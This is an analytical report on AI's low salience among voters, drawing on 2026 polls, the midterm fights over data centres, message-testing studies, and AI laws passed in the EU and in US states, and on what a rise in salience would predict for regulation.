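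The Hart poll is the easiest to set apart. Climate Power, a campaign group, released it, and it covered data centres in closely contested places where Democrats had campaigned hard against building them. A lead on data centres may not extend to AI in general.

The other three could all be accurate, because so many people have no settled view. If the 51% of Pew's sample who said "neither" had to choose a party and split 60 to 40 for the Democrats, the Democrats would lead by about 9 points overall. If they split 55 to 45 for the Republicans, the Republicans would lead by about 6. A small difference in wording, in the sample or in that week's news could produce either split, so these polls are best read as showing that neither party yet has a clear advantage on AI.

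Democrats tried hardest to make opposition to data centres their issue. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line stances in their platforms. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) reports that in Texas, Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium and the Senate candidate James Talarico wanted to end a sales-tax exemption that may cost the state $3.3 billion. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers".

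Republicans also turned against data centres. On 21 September the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to halt data-centre permits, Stanciuc reports, but he still lost to Hinojosa. When both candidates oppose data centres, voters hear more about the subject but have less reason to base their vote on it. That could explain why, in post-election polls, many people rated the issue as important but few named it as the reason for their vote.

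Either party could adopt a message about helping workers who lose jobs to AI. Blue Rose Research asked people whether government should put helping those workers first, even if it reduces tech companies' profits, or help the companies keep innovating. Fifty-eight percent chose the workers, including 67% of Kamala Harris voters and 50% of Donald Trump voters, while 20% chose the companies. If one party made helping workers its own position, AI might rise in the rankings as the party repeated it. Nobody has tested this, and party ownership of the issue remains the most speculative of the proposed causes.

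### Messages

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which descriptions of AI's risks people find most likely to make them act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk (AI causing human extinction), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

The survey used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), in which people choose the most and least compelling items from a small set. Each person saw 15 sets of four randomly drawn messages, so each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey. Unlike an importance rating, MaxDiff forces people to make trade-offs.

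Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children came second, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Existential risk scored lowest and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. A message's theme mattered more than its style. The average for mental health was pulled down by one message, in which someone described AI as a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. The theme's other two messages were about as likely to be chosen best as worst.

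Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weak result for extinction with findings from psychology that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. These explanations are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them. A simpler explanation is that many people think extinction is unlikely, as polls cited in the paper have found.

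The result is also relative. Each person picked the best of four messages, so a theme could finish last and still persuade many people. The survey had no control group, and it asked people which message would make them act but did not check whether they signed a petition or called a representative. The paper's four authors want to mobilise the public on AI risk, and three of them work for organisations that campaign or advise on the subject.

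A compelling message about AI does not necessarily make people name it as a top problem. Blue Rose Research, whose tests also favoured messages about jobs and corporate profits, measured support for the Democrats rather than AI's rank. Trippenbach and colleagues believe that talking about everyday harms can raise AI's salience, which their own evidence suggests is low. In their survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland), people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

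*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a design that could be adapted to test salience directly. Participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of articles and answered again. One group read about severe, large-scale risks from AI, to check whether a single sitting could measurably change people's views. Researchers could add an open question about the country's most important problem, ask it before any mention of AI, and repeat it a few weeks later. With about 420 people in each group, they could expect to detect a rise from 1% to 4% in the share naming AI.

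Even a persuasive message about AI's risk to jobs might not change how highly voters rank AI. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues ran, people cared deeply about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, and seldom connected the risk with politics.

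## Judging what AI's rank means for regulation

Campaigners who test messages about AI want laws, and they expect lawmakers to pass them once voters rank AI higher. Political scientists have found some support for this. Lawmakers tend to follow public opinion more closely on issues that voters care about, so broad support for AI rules may have little effect while AI ranks low. But on issues that few voters watch, small groups of officials, experts and companies often settle policy among themselves, and they can write rules as well as block them. The European Union and three American states passed laws on advanced AI between 2024 and 2026, when hardly anyone named AI as a top national problem.

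### How much support AI rules have

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 91% of American adults surveyed in September 2026 called AI guardrails important, including 74% who called them very important. 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Only 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the companies' leaders.

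In Gallup's poll that month, 1% of respondents named technology as the country's top problem. Even if all of them supported independent standards, they would have made up only about one in 86 supporters.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October had similar results among registered voters. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. Most voters thought the Trump administration (57%) and Congress (54%) were not taking AI's risks seriously enough. In the same poll, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 60% who saw illegal immigration as one. In responses to Gallup's open question, however, immigration ranks far ahead of AI.

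Even a question about urgency does not measure salience if the pollster asks about AI alone. In a May Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*), but they did not have to say what the government should put off to do so.

Support also depends on whether people hear the other side. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an American advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters in June. According to AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 86% agreed, without being shown a counter-argument, that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". After reading a short case for and against government safety testing, 59% supported it and 23% opposed it. The policies differ, so the 27-point gap doesn't show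 the effect of counter-arguments alone. It is still a reason to be cautious about the highest figures, because opponents of a real bill would make their case loudly.

Competition with China would probably be part of that case. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before innovation, but 69% also said staying ahead of China was important. Quinnipiac did not ask whether safety or staying ahead mattered more. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that slightly fewer than half of adults in an AP-NORC poll published a week later called competing with China highly important.

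### When lawmakers follow opinion

In a 2003 review of research on opinion and policy, the sociologist Paul Burstein found that public opinion had affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases researchers had measured, and that the effect was large enough to matter in at least a third. The effect was stronger on salient issues, and it remained after researchers accounted for lobby groups and parties. Burstein warned that these conclusions might not extend to issues nobody had studied.

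In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated support for 39 policies in each American state and checked whether the state had adopted what its majority wanted. Policy matched the majority only about half the time, but states were much more likely to adopt a policy the more people supported it.

Both findings can hold if states wait for more than a bare majority. If every state adopted a policy once 70% of its residents favoured it, policy would respond to opinion, but states with support between 50% and 70% would fail to do what their majorities want. Lax and Phillips found that policy matched majority opinion more often on salient issues, and that salience was among the strongest influences, along with term limits and how professional the legislature was. Support for independent AI safety standards, at 86%, would exceed almost any such threshold,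 so low salience is one plausible reason Congress has not required them.

Lax and Phillips compared different issues at one time, and issues differ in many ways besides salience. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* tracks seven prominent health and immigration policies over time. The gap between opinion and policy narrowed somewhat, and states were more likely to move towards the majority when that majority was large. In Persano's thesis on policies enacted between 2018 and 2022, abortion and gun control policies responded most strongly to differences in opinion, but several technical policies with low salience, including renewable-energy mandates, matched the majority more often. Bills on AI audits and incident reports are more like these technical policies.

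The choice of issues to study may also make governments look more responsive than they are. Pollsters ask about subjects already in the news, so studies that begin with poll questions leave out most of what governments do. *Democracy's Denominator* instead started from the national policy agenda between 1947 and 2000 and found little or no relationship between public opinion and policy outcomes across hundreds of issues.

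There is better evidence that salience affects what lawmakers discuss. *Who Leads?* describes earlier research by Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, who found that changes in Gallup's most-important-problem answers correlated closely with changes in the share of congressional hearings on the same issue. Hearings might cause public concern, so *Who Leads?* used the timing of Twitter messages in 2013 and 2014 to test whether lawmakers or the public took up topics first. Members of Congress followed the public's choice of topics more often than they led it, but they followed their own supporters' choices more than those of the general public.

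A rough calculation shows why salience should matter to a politician. In a congressional district where 300,000 people vote and opinion matches Quinnipiac's, 258,000 favour independent standards and 27,000 oppose them. If a candidate who backs the standards gains 1% of those in favour from her rival and loses 1% of those against to her rival, she gains a net 2,310 votes and her margin improves by 1.5 points. Few seats are close enough for that to change the result. If 10% on each side switched, her margin would improve by 15 points, which most politicians would notice. The gain disappears if her rival takes the same position.

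### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, which matter greatly to companies and very little to voters. He concludes in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper 2010) that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". He calls the politics of low-salience issues quiet politics. Companies know more than legislators about technical subjects, governments leave the details to committees that include company experts, and journalists rely on business people for explanations. Companies can gain influence in these ways without large donations, and few voters hear about it.

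Consultations on AI policy draw in few members of the public. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia. In each country, fewer than 1% of people took part, and officials did little to show how they had used the replies. Companies and organised groups are most likely to hear of a consultation and have staff to answer it.

Trippenbach and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that as long as AI is a low priority for voters, elites and institutions will decide policy, and that in the United States the result will suit the technology industry.

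One weakness in this reasoning is that companies are not the only groups that benefit when voters pay little attention. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) cites research showing that powerful Danish unions use the same methods. It also notes that deference to business expertise breaks down when companies disagree. AI companies are divided over regulation. Anthropic endorsed California's law on advanced AI and gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for regulation, while the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded a rival group that opposes strict state rules. Safety researchers and officials can have a large influence in such a dispute, even if few voters are watching.

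An industry can lose influence even when voters don't rise up against it. An article in American Affairs describes Mark Smith's study of well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, because the issues that unite business are often ones that voters notice too.

### Laws passed while few voters were watching

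**The EU AI Act.** The EU passed this broad law against the wishes of many companies, through a process that most Europeans did not follow. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. In the German surveys that ended that month, most people could not name any issue connected with AI. Officials and members of the European Parliament drove the law. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of the most general AI models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, but the final text kept binding duties for these developers. The Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024.

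The delay also drew little public attention. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission for a two-year pause, and that November the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties were due to begin, and moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, a measure legislators added after a public scandal in January 2026 over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

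In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Technology companies and the White House wanted the ban, and Senator Ted Cruz promoted it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed it, as did 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups and musicians worried about imitations of their voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

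Gallup's technology category was below 1% on average both before and after that vote, so voters' priorities cannot have forced it. State officials were defending their own powers, and the musicians and parents had specific harms in mind. Public opinion did favor their position, though. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 68% of adults in August 2025 wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 50% wanted states to be free to regulate until Congress passes a law, 20% wanted states to set their own rules without that condition, and 16% would have barred states from regulating. The industry's allies found a route that required no vote in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

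California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI bill, in September 2024 after strong opposition from technology companies. He asked a panel of academics for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that drew on their report. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and safety groups sponsored them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require independent audits, which SB 1047 would have.

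New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, at the urging of Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and brought the duties closer to California's. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The negotiations between the governor's office, the sponsors and the companies are a good example of quiet politics, because a tenfold cut in the fine would have been harder to make if many voters had been following the bill.

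Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026, when 2% of American adults told Pew that technology or AI was the issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. Illinois legislators may have been able to go further than California and New York while AI still ranked low because they could build on those two states' earlier laws.

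Three large federal AI proposals were before Congress or in draft at the start of December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act come from Democrats, and the SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Companies have also pushed their own versions. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had circulated a draft requiring the government to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model, and that the company promised to rewrite a clause on overriding state laws after the draft leaked. President Trump preferred voluntary commitments from the companies, which he announced on 29 September.

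| Decision | AI's salience at about that time | Who pushed for it | What the law does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, proposed 2021, passed 2024 | Most Germans named no AI issue (2020–21) | Commission, European Parliament | Binding duties, including for general models |
| Senate vote, July 2025 | Under 1% (Gallup) | State officials, child-safety groups, musicians | Keeps state laws in force |
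| SB 53, September 2025 | Under 1% (Gallup) | Senator Wiener, safety groups | Published frameworks, incident reports |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | About 1% (Gallup) | Bores and Gounardes | Similar duties, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| EU delay, July 2026 | No EU-wide figure | Companies, Commission | Later dates for high-risk duties |
| SB 315, July 2026 | Under 0.5% (Gallup), 2% (Pew) | State legislators | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
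| Federal bills, December 2026 | 1% (Gallup, September), 35% (AP-NORC, October) | Mainly Democrats, one Republican | Not passed |

These cases show that lawmakers sometimes act on AI even when voters don't put it near the top of the list. They fit quiet politics better, which let sponsors with expertise get a law through but also let companies then reduce or delay its obligations. The American state laws mostly require companies to disclose information, which is less than the binding independent standards that 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported.

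The evidence cannot show how much more regulation would have passed if voters had ranked AI higher, because AI has never ranked high anywhere while lawmakers were deciding. National polls also miss differences between states. The nearest comparison is data centres, which were a major issue for voters in particular towns. Opponents there won bans and other tough restrictions almost every time they put them to voters. But a town already controls its land, and a measure can pass there with a simple majority, whereas a law on AI models has to get through committees, two chambers and a governor or president.

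### What congressional staff believe

Culpepper argues that voters influence governments only when governments think voters are paying attention, so what people in Congress believe about voters matters. In Punchbowl News' April 2026 survey of senior congressional staff, 6% put AI and data centres among voters' top three issues (7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff). AI ranked eighth or ninth out of ten issues. Its exact rank is unclear because the published total for crime, 9%, is higher than both parties' figures and so cannot be right.

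Staff did not predict voters' answers especially well. Only 5% expected voting rights and protecting democracy to be among the top issues, but in November about 3 in 10 voters named the state of democracy as the country's most important issue. Their predictions about AI were roughly right when judged by what drove people's votes, but too low when judged by whether data centres were a major factor. The national rankings alone would not have shown the local anger.

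The staff answered the survey in April, before the autumn campaign. By October, many candidates from both parties were running against the expansion of AI, according to Claims Journal. The staff might give a higher figure now, and asking them again would be a better guide to what Congress will do than another poll of voters.

### Campaign money

Crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million on the 2026 elections, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Super PACs are American political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. In 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues credited the cryptocurrency industry with great political success and warned that AI groups were copying it.

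In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races that news organisations had called by the morning after the election. The side backed by the two industries' super PACs had lost nine of them. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races, about 73% of the total, and $28.3 million on the winning side. They could still claim many victories, because most of the races they entered were in safe seats.

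AI super PACs lost their largest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they supported also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, a pro-regulation group funded by Anthropic and unrelated to the British polling firm of the same name, called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

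That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, so Republicans in close races were likely to lose no matter who paid for their advertisements. A fair test would compare Republicans who received AI money with similar Republicans who received none. White's totals also combine two industries, so they don't show how much the AI groups spent or how those groups did on their own.

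Still, a donation can help an industry even when it doesn't decide a race. Lawmakers who saw money arrive in a colleague's race may be careful about the next AI bill, and a group that supports dozens of safe incumbents has friends in Congress afterwards. The theory of quiet politics predicts that this kind of influence works best when voters don't notice it, but in 2026 they did. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to hostility from both parties.

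### What could go wrong if AI ranked high

Legislators who have to act quickly may write bad laws. Britain's Parliament passed the Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 within months of a series of widely reported attacks. The act banned the pit bull terrier and a few other types of dog, but hospital admissions for dog bites in England have risen since. An AI law written in the weeks after an accident could similarly restrict whatever product was in the news without addressing the general problem. A quick law can still be reasonable when the harm is clear, as with the European ban on fake nude images, which was quick by EU standards.

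Greater attention could also make AI a more partisan issue. In AIPI's June poll, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred regulatory guardrails to no regulation, a gap of 5 points. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, the gap was 19 points on stricter regulation and 26 points on limiting data-centre construction, which 69% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans supported, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). The questions differ, so the gap may not really have widened. But Trump has become associated with a light approach to AI, and 56% of registered voters disapproved of his handling of it in November, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. If voters start to judge AI policy by their opinion of Trump, Republican support for rules may fall. Most federal bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so a bill that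 lost either party's support would probably fail.

Culpepper raises a related worry about what he calls "high-volume, low-content noisy politics". Populist campaigns can weaken companies' influence on a technical subject, but they do so partly by rejecting expertise in general, and AI regulators need experts. Noisy politics doesn't reliably favour the public's side either. For example, Swiss business associations defeated a proposed inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small family firms.

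Voters may also focus on harms that a given campaigner considers minor. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents that act by themselves. But data centres were the AI issue that moved votes in 2026, and a county that bans them does nothing about either danger, because the company can train the same model elsewhere. If job losses push AI up the rankings, voters will probably demand help for workers. That would seem the wrong priority to someone who fears human extinction, but not to someone who has just lost a job.

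A high rank may help a bill pass, but public attention may fade before regulators have to enforce the law. All five British issues that peaked and then fell did so within five and a half years. The EU's duties for high-risk systems are now due to begin in December 2027, six years and eight months after the Commission proposed them, and companies won a delay to them in the meantime. Even the proposed American SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to bring most of its measures into force.

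### What to predict from a rise

The table gives the predictions that different changes in the polls would support. These predictions are judgements based on the evidence above, and the American ones assume that Gallup keeps its current question and answer categories.

| Change in the record | Reasonable to expect | Not justified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup's technology category goes from 1% to 2% in one month | Nothing, since chance often produces such a change | Any prediction about laws |
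| It stays at 4% or more for several months | More hearings and bills, and more candidates with a position on AI | A federal law within the year |
| It reaches about 11%, where inflation stood in July 2026 | Votes in Congress, firm positions from party leaders, heavier spending by industry | A strict law, or attention that lasts until the law takes effect |
| It jumps after an accident or scandal | A narrow law on that particular harm | General rules for advanced AI |
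| Importance ratings rise but unprompted answers do not | More campaign advertisements that mention AI | Lawmakers putting AI ahead of the cost of living |
| Local data-centre restrictions spread and AI's national rank stays flat | Higher costs and fewer sites for AI companies | Rules on how companies test their models |
| Nothing changes | More state laws on disclosure or audits, and quiet changes to existing rules | A halt to AI legislation |

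The first things to check when predicting a particular bill's outcome are who is sponsoring it, whether the governor or president would sign it, and whether AI companies are divided over it. New York's RAISE Act changed between June and December 2025 far more because of the governor than because of the polls.
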